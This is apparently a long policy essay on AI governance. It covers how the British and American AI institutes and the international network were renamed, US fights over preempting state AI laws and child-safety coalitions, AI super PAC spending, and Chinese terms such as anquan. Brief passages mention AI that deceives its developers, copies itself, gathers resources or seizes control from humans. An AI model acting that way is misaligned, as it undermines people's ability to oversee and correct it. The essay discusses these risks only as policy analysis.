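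CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for what Lutnick's department calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Newsom had used the same phrase when he vetoed California's first AI safety bill. The focus on demonstrable risks gives CAISI a reason to spend less time on dangers that have not yet appeared, including the more extreme forms of loss of control.

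CAISI also has tasks that reflect competition between countries. It compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in foreign systems and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. FedScoop judged its main role largely unchanged. MacKenzie, in an advocacy group's announcement titled *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited bipartisan support with preserving the institute's core mission.

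Later events suggest that Trump's government took up security without needing to use the word. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In November the Justice Department created a task force against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who might exploit American AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's name uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, instead of "security".

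### A network for measurement and four summits

The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 without adopting "security", becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, said it aimed to "advance AI safety".

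The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Another likely reason is that the members no longer agreed on a name for their own institutes, though all of them worked on measurement. Britain had chosen "security", the United States had chosen "standards and innovation", and Canada still used "safety".

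"Measurement" also describes the network's work fairly accurately. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members later met in Seoul to compare ways of testing advanced models. But a neutral name does not settle which dangers are most important to measure, and it cannot make governments cooperate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

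The summits changed names too. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) says that each name change, including those of the institutes, had its own cause, but that they all moved away from the idea that governments should check models for catastrophic risks before release.

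However, a summit's title does not reliably indicate its results. The Seoul summit did not have "safety" in its title, but companies made their promises about severe risks there, and governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the international network of AI safety institutes.

### Which election changed the names?

Labour kept the name AI Safety Institute for seven months after replacing the Conservatives in the British election of July 2024, so the election does not explain the new name very well. On 15 January 2025 the government still planned to put the institute "on a permanent footing" under the old name, according to a UK Parliament (2025) record. Kyle changed the name a month later, after Trump had returned to office and days after Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.

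Meyer concluded that Britain was falling into line with Trump. The dates support this, but nobody involved has confirmed it, and the British government had its own reasons to emphasise economic growth. It announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

In the United States, the threatened job cuts and the instruction to partner scientists both came months before the new name, so the name cannot have caused them. The change of president probably led to all three.

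The British government could have made most of its changes without renaming the institute. The Home Office could have worked with a safety institute, and Kyle could have told the staff to stop studying bias. The new name probably influenced how people outside the institute understood these decisions more than it influenced the decisions themselves.

### Does "security" protect an institute?

Supporters of "security" hope that governments of any party will keep paying for it, but there is little evidence so far. Britain's institute survived a change of governing party while it still had "safety" in its name. Under "security", it has faced only the easier test of a new prime minister from the same party, when Labour's Andy Burnham took office in 2026. Computer Weekly reported that he planned to abolish the technology department to which the institute belonged, but the institute still received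 its additional £120 million that October. In the United States, testing continued under a name that included neither word.

There is even less evidence for the hope that the word "security" will bring in money from defence budgets. Kyle announced defence partners for the institute, who bring expertise on weapons, but its regular funding still comes from the science budget.

A better argument for the word "security" is that it brings in suitable methods. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) observes that governments want to learn from established industries, which often manage safety and security separately. In aviation, for example, safety rules cover technical standards and operating procedures, while airport security tries to stop attackers. An institute that studies how criminals use AI can learn more from the security tradition. But the paper warns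 that officials who treat safety and security as one thing may neglect one of them.

### Harm without an attacker, and other objections

On the day of Kyle's announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made the most common objection, that an AI system running a power grid or water supply could malfunction and cause a disaster without any attacker. The group compared focusing on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. But it thought the institute's remit mattered more than its name, and did not want American officials to waste time on the word.

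One reply is that the attacker can be an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) defines AI security to include containing potentially malicious AI agents, protecting models from theft and using AI in cyber defence. This definition covers an agent that deceives its developers, but not a program that misreads a pressure gauge. In practice, the British institute goes further than either definition, since its fund for "AI security" also invited research on protecting critical systems from failure.

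Bias has no such place in the new remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told Meyer that it was unclear who would now deal with harms the government had promised to address. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in his letter that his department had a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and a programme on responsible use of AI. This is only a partial answer, because the institute is the body with early access to the most capable models.

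Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared instead that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to AI being approved for military use before it was ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. The case for independence has become stronger since OpenAI and Anthropic began to fund the Alignment Project, because the AI Security Institute, which runs the project, also tests their models. But the institute depended on the companies' cooperation before it was renamed, and restoring the old name would not change that.

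Critics also associate security work with secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* partly supports them, arguing that the new remit gives people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge decisions. But it also finds the institute more transparent than any voluntary scheme, because the institute publishes its evaluation reports and shares its testing software. The institute still publishes, though outsiders cannot tell how much it withholds.

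The new names may also encourage rivalry between states. Kyle wanted the democratic world to "maintain our leadership in AI", and CAISI's task list openly mentions adversaries. However, the network left out China from the start, when its name still included "safety", even though China had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier.

Some failures have more to do with the institute's powers than with whether its name says "safety" or "security". The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She pointed out that even Steve Bannon now wanted governments to vet models before release. In January 2025, British ministers promised binding rules for the largest developers, but Parliament had not passed any by early 2026.

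## Child safety and Big Tech in American coalitions, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 large technology companies urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down. Using federal law to override state law in this way is called preemption. The companies' campaign gave parents, social conservatives, unions, state attorneys general and AI safety groups a common opponent. These groups could work together without agreeing on whether AI might cause human extinction.

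### The Senate vote of July 2025

Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the ban the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

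Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected partly because the ban threatened state laws that protect children online. She also wanted to save her state's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to copy a singer's voice without consent. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, offered her a compromise. The ban would last five years, and states could still enforce "generally applicable" laws, including child online safety laws, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

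A generally applicable law is one not written only for AI, such as a rule that every online service must check its users' ages. Under the compromise, a chatbot company could have argued in court that the age check was an undue burden. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) reports that critics expected many such lawsuits. The Institute for Law and AI thought the wording would also fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, though Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute disagreed, the magazine *Reason* reported. The exemption would have given even less protection to California's SB 53, then still a bill, because Wiener had written the bill specifically for AI models.

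Blackburn accepted the deal and abandoned it a day later, citing "problems with the language". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it, and blamed outside interests, including China and a teachers' union leader, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, said states could now "protect our kids from the harms of completely unregulated AI", as quoted in The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

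Blackburn and Sanders both opposed a measure that their own party's president wanted, which is good evidence of child safety's influence. But Blackburn was also defending musicians, and governors have an interest in keeping their powers. The vote margin probably exaggerates the opposition too, because Cruz had thought a day earlier that he could win, and once his deal collapsed few senators had a reason to vote for a losing proposal.

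### What the partners wanted

Public Citizen, a consumer group, described the ban's opponents as an alliance of both parties, social conservatives, doctors, and groups for parents' rights and online child protection. The opponents also included parents who blamed chatbots for a child's death. The best-known cases are those of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024, and Adam Raine, who died in 2025. Several bereaved parents testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

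Other partners had different reasons. Religious conservatives might object to a chatbot taking over part of a parent's role, and populists to a rich company escaping the law. Attorneys general wanted to keep enforcing their states' laws. Unions worried about jobs, and the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, was among the groups that challenged a later House proposal. AI safety groups wanted to keep state laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

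The coalition's members could all defend a state's right to pass AI laws without agreeing on which laws it should pass. This made opposition to preemption a good coalition magnet, in Béland and Cox's sense. It also meant that anyone could try to split the coalition by offering some members the laws they cared about most.

### Later attempts and the child safety exemptions

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it called "onerous".

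Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that a president cannot abolish state laws. The order repealed nothing, but federal pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

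In Congress, supporters of preemption repeatedly made concessions on child safety. The table shows what they offered and what states would have given up.

| Proposal | Offer on child safety | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's compromise, 2025 | States keep general child safety laws that place no undue burden on AI | Most other AI laws, for five years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | States can still enforce general laws that protect children | The power to regulate AI development |
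| White House talks with senators, June 2026 | Congress passes the Kids Online Safety Act and a requirement to check users' ages | AI laws, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | States keep their protections for minors | The power to place new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Chilson called the White House framework an attempt to "build a larger tent", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The June talks went further, because Congress would have passed new child safety laws in return for the ban. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that Blackburn led the work on the text and that free speech groups objected.

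The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones. It grew out of a longer draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Neither the draft nor the bill would stop states from protecting children who use chatbots.

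### Two networks of AI money

AI companies or their investors gave money to both sides of the argument. Much of it went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. The spending figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November 2026 elections, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

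| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Main funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others, some of them anonymous |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
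| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

A coalition that campaigned against Big Tech had one of the leading AI companies as an ally. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the company barred the recipients from spending its money on elections, though the gift may have freed other donors' money for that purpose. The non-profit also started a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

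The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. The campaign against Bores led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

The election results are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which explains much of its higher success rate. It also won less loyalty than it may have hoped for. After it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI regulation.

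### What the advertisements talked about

Most voters would not have known that these advertisements had anything to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another supporting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also praised Trump to some voters and criticised him to others. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an Oregon advertisement, paid for by the AI industry, about a congresswoman who stood up to drug companies.

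Public First did use child safety in a few places. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that the group launched advertisements in February 2026 praising Blackburn, then running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety. Its advertisements for Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, praised his support for keeping AI chips away from China. In June 2026 Blackburn was leading the talks to trade state AI laws for child safety laws. Her priorities hadn't changed, but they only partly overlapped with Public First's.

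Candidates talked about AI more openly than the super PACs did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used anger about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, had entered the Ohio Senate race with advertisements against the Republican, Jon Husted, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

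Extinction also came up, but as a complaint about the companies. Listeners could share this complaint without believing that AI might cause extinction. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff said that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction.

It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the result. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Democrats won in many places where AI was not the main subject, and voters often cite an issue that fits a choice they would have made anyway.

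### Which messages people prefer

The best evidence for talking about children comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, in a study led by the Seismic Foundation. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions online on 20 and 21 October 2025. For each question, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, a participant therefore saw each message about three times. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

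Messages about jobs scored best on average, and messages about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had the most similar scores of any theme, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. They also appealed to people who were not parents. Existential risk scored worst overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trump voters and the oldest participants were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

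The method measures preferences more sharply than asking people to rate each message, because respondents can't call every message excellent. However, it only ranks the messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade someone who hears no others. Three messages is also a small sample for a whole theme. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled the mental health average down from neutral.

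The experiment also did not measure whether people would sign a petition or call a legislator, which matters because Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So although the jobs theme did best in the test, it might recruit fewer campaigners than child safety.

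They also point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected to AI. This suggests that a specific tragedy can make people look for a remedy. But the Senate's 99 to 1 vote came almost two months earlier, so the surge in searches cannot explain it.

The research firm Engagious also studied how to persuade people of catastrophic risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to scripts, to show how they reacted to each part. The scripts started with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then moved on to catastrophe and the need for regulation.

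In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Conservatives then found catastrophic risk plausible too, and many participants were horrified.

This makes sense, because an incident is harder to dismiss than a prediction from someone who sells the technology. But Engagious made other changes too. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious was also looking for arguments in favour of safety rules, and its summary gives no scores or number of participants, so the result is more useful as a suggestion for a larger experiment than as a measurement.

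Another of its findings may be more useful to campaigners. Even in July, participants supported all six of the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory incident reports
- a kill switch
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local control over data centres

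Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. If larger studies find the same, campaigners could win support for such measures without first persuading people that AI might kill everyone.

### Did support carry over to catastrophic risk?

A Utah bill offers the most direct test because it covered both public safety and child protection. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish a public safety plan. Developers would also need a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate.

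Including a child protection plan did not get the bill passed, even in a conservative state. Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle, since Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to propose the bill again. But although it combines child safety and catastrophic risk, he said at a debate in December that states should keep control of matters such as children's online safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

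Other states passed their own chatbot laws. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 forbids developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. It passed with support from both parties, but it covers what chatbots tell users and does not address the risk of a developer losing control of a model.

The main evidence on the other side comes from California, where groups that campaign for children and parents supported SB 53. Their support may have helped the bill become law, but its lighter requirements probably helped more.

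Companies can also support child safety while opposing broader rules. Leading the Future says it favours sensible regulation to protect children, but its affiliated non-profit urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. For a company that builds advanced models, adding an age check to its chatbot is probably a smaller concession than accepting an audit of its training methods.

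The federal bill on catastrophic risk seems to owe more to agreement between safety advocates and large developers than to parents' anger about chatbots. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said both groups already supported disclosure and outside audits.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. This suggests that conservative hostility to AI companies can extend to the most advanced models, but the state acted after the Hugging Face break-in, which is at least as likely a cause as concern for children. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

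### The position in December 2026

By early December Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal law on catastrophic risk. The Democrats had won both chambers in November, which improved the states' chances of keeping their laws. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that would make its rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but preserving those that protect people more.

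According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. The technology industry still wanted a single national standard. Someone would also have to decide which state laws protect people more, and a company that dislikes a state's law would probably dispute that decision in court.

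The Democrats will have 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. Trump can still veto whatever passes. Any federal law will therefore still need the support of conservatives who distrust AI companies, and they will have to vote for specific duties for developers, which is harder than voting against a ban.

### Is it opportunistic to campaign on child safety?

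Critics can argue that AI safety groups use children to win support for an agenda that is really about extinction. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). He meant that the company was frightening people to obtain rules that would benefit it. Critics could raise the same suspicion about child safety campaigns, though Sacks was not talking about them.

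The campaigners' own research gives this charge some support, because it describes deliberately using people's existing concerns to raise new ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks more generally. Engagious wanted to gain credibility by talking about current problems, then use that credibility to introduce catastrophic ones.

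Campaigners can reply that the harm to children is real and that parents' groups joined for their own reasons. Campaigners can also be open about the larger concern, since Engagious's script explicitly mentioned catastrophic risk to listeners. A state that keeps the power to regulate AI can use it for both chatbots and dangerous models, so the groups fighting preemption had a common interest.

Politicians have made the same accusation against supporters of preemption. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said the White House framework avoided holding companies accountable "under the guise of protecting children, communities, and creators". Since both sides appeal to child safety, asking what a proposal would do for children is more useful than asking who is making it. The Kids Online Safety Act at least addresses children's use of the internet, even if its sponsors traded away other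 protections to pass it. Most of the policies that Engagious tested would do much less for the parents in its script. A kill switch for an escaped model, for example, would not change what a chatbot tells a teenager.

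## Anquan: one Chinese word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese minister could not easily rename a safety institute a security institute, as Britain did in 2025. An official who speaks of AI anquan may be referring to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, a thief who copies a model, or an essay that questions Communist Party rule. An English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and foreign readers may draw conclusions from that choice even though the official didn't make it.

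### How Chinese writers mark the difference

Chinese writers usually make the meaning clear by adding another word. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, distinguished AI *anquan* from network *anquan* and data *anquan*. It said AI was harder to test and older ways of managing risk did not fit it well.

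Chinese also has a word, *anbao*, for protection against people who mean harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. Writers on AI could borrow this distinction, but policy documents normally use *anquan* for both safety and security.

When a writer uses anquan without a qualifier, readers have to infer its meaning from context. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's leaders, called for a system to supervise AI anquan. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told China Media Project that this meant public safety rather than control of online content, because the phrase appeared in a section on public security and safety. But according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the official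 explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. An official from Jiangsu Province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on the safety of the most advanced models.

Translators have no settled rule for anquan. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) often uses "safety/security". DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" for a CAICT text that discusses Asimov's laws of robotics, which most English speakers would associate with safety. The English word varies even between papers by the same authors. Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing co-wrote both *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (2026) and *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and both Chinese titles use anquan.

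The distinction between safety and security also disappears when English is translated into Chinese. British and American cybersecurity agencies published a Chinese version of their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which uses anquan for "secure". Its list of contributors also uses anquan for "Security" in the name of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and for "Safety" in the name of Stanford's Center for AI Safety.

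### Is English unusual?

The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that criticised the British institute's new name, called English "one of the few languages that differentiates between safety and security". The evidence from four other languages is mixed.

| Language | Everyday words | How specialists separate the two ideas |
|---|---|---|
| French | *sécurité*, *sûreté* | In aviation, *sécurité* is safety and *sûreté* is security. In nuclear power it is usually the reverse |
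| German | *Sicherheit* | Compounds, such as *Betriebssicherheit* (safe operation) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security), or the English words |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | An adjective. In nuclear power, *seguridad tecnológica* is safety and *seguridad física* is security |
| Japanese | *anzen* | *Anzen hoshō* for national security, and *sekyuriti*, from English, for computers |

German and Spanish, much like Chinese, each have one word for both safety and security. French has two, but they have different meanings in aviation and nuclear engineering, so a French speaker who knows them from aviation could misunderstand a nuclear engineer. The Japanese word *anzen* has the same characters as *anquan*, and Japan avoided the ambiguity by borrowing the English word "safety" for the name of its AI safety institute.

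The Center for AI Policy is right that many people use a single word for both safety and security, but four languages are too few to establish how rare the English distinction is. Specialists in all four languages can still distinguish the two ideas when they need to, as Chinese nuclear experts do, so Chinese AI policy is vague partly by choice.

### The official translations

In September 2024 TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a voluntary framework on AI risk in Chinese and English. Its Chinese title uses *anquan*. The official English version, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), has "safety" in the title but switches between "safety" and "security" in the text.

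| Part of the framework | Official English | What a foreign reader might expect | What TC260 includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principle | Equal emphasis on "development and security" | National defence | A general formula from Chinese diplomacy |
| What AI writes or shows | "Information and content safety" | Protection of users | National and "ideological security" as well |
| Chips and software | "Supply chain security" | Tampering by spies | Foreign export restrictions |
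| AI in cars, hospitals and finance | "Economic and social security risks" | Deliberate attacks | Wrong decisions by AI as well as attacks |

The formula in the first row comes from the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In the Chinese text, the government asks countries to pursue "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" anquan. Liu and Xu (2025), two scholars at a Chinese university, use the same four adjectives to present AI governance as part of the state's wider Global Security Initiative. "Security" was already the usual English translation of anquan in this formula, so the translator probably had little choice.

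The framework is broader than the technical document about accidents and rogue AI that a foreign reader might expect from its title. It covers both, including AI that copies itself, gathers resources and tries to "seize control from humans". But TC260 lists this danger under ethical risks, after discrimination and changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education. Under the framework, American limits on chip exports would also count as an AI safety risk, a classification few Western safety researchers would accept.

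Other translators used "security". Two days after the framework's release, the state newspaper China Daily (2024) called it the "AI Security Governance Framework", as did an American law firm in Mark (2024), *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. That name makes it sound like advice on protecting against hackers. A year later, China Daily used "Safety" for the second version in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, but a link in the article still used "security" for the first.

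TC260 published the second version in September 2025, again in both languages. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version adds risks to society, such as job losses, and grades risks on five levels from "low" to "extremely serious". The English title kept the word "safety", and the contents had moved closer to what Western researchers mean by it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a new principle that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" and a proposal for circuit breakers in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the new version had brought existential risks into policy.

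A national standard has more force than the framework, which is guidance. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is an American translation of such a standard. The full Chinese title uses anquan twice, and CSET translates the first as part of "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety". In its introduction to an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET says the draft deals mainly with content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of its monopoly on power. An English reader might take "safety" to mean that the standard is mostly about accidents.

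### The name of China's institute

China's counterpart to the British and American institutes opened in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its Chinese name literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its official English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. The English name puts "safety" before "development" and replaces "research network" with "association".

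From the English name, a foreign reader would probably expect an organisation that tests models and puts safety first. Its representatives encouraged that expectation by calling it China's version of an AI safety institute. But Singer and colleagues found few signs that it tested models itself. It mainly represents China abroad, on behalf of existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. One member, an industrial development centre with little record in AI policy, may be there to argue for economic growth. The Chinese name fits the government's priorities better, since officials have put growth ahead of limits on AI.

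The word "safety" was still a reasonable choice. Singer and colleagues say that CnAISDA focuses on catastrophic risks, unlike many newer institutes in other countries. The word also helped present CnAISDA as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, though Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that same month.

### Alignment, controllability and loss of control

*Duiqi* (对齐), the usual Chinese term for alignment, means to line things up, like the edges of a column of text. It is mostly a research term. Chinese scientists have published surveys of alignment methods, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has a test of "value alignment" for Chinese-language models. Like the English term, *duiqi* does not specify whose values a model should follow. The Chinese regulator partly answers that question for companies in China by expecting their models to respect "core socialist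 values".

Officials more often use *kekong* (可控), or controllable. In 2019 a national committee on AI governance made *anquan kekong* one of its eight *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. Xi's 2023 initiative called for AI that was more anquan, reliable, kekong and fair, and CAICT repeated the list in a 2024 report on managing AI risk. The cybersecurity agency behind the second framework promised "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

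Kekong does not specify who should be in control. An engineer may use it to mean that operators can switch a system off, while a propaganda official may mean that the state can decide what the system outputs. The two goals overlap because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

*Shikong* (失控) means loss of control, and people also use it for a car that skids off the road. In 2023, CAICT discussed humans losing control of AI, and Zhou Bowen, who leads the Shanghai laboratory, has warned about it too. The official translations also use "loss of control" for other risks. In the first framework, it refers to AI systems in fields such as traffic and energy failing because of misuse or an attack. In the second, it refers to terrorists obtaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first framework describes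 an AI takeover as AI "becoming uncontrollable", so a search for "loss of control" would miss the most relevant passage.

### A sentence that both sides signed

In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists signed an open letter in Oxford. Singer and colleagues quote its main claim, which avoids or leaves open most points on which the two sides might disagree:

- "Coordinated global action" is critical. The sentence does not say who should coordinate it. China prefers the United Nations, while the British and American governments were about to set up their own institutes.
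- The action should cover "AI safety research and governance". In Chinese, "safety" becomes anquan, which could include censorship.
- It should prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". This narrows the subject to the most advanced systems, but does not say whether companies, governments or an international body should control them.
- The danger is "unacceptable risks to humanity". A chatbot that criticises the Party is hardly a risk to humanity, so censorship is difficult to justify under this wording. However, the sentence doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

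"Safety" is the vaguest word in the claim, but the words around it make its meaning fairly clear. The claim does not mention democracy, human rights, military AI or export controls. Mentioning any of these would probably have lost it signatures on one side.

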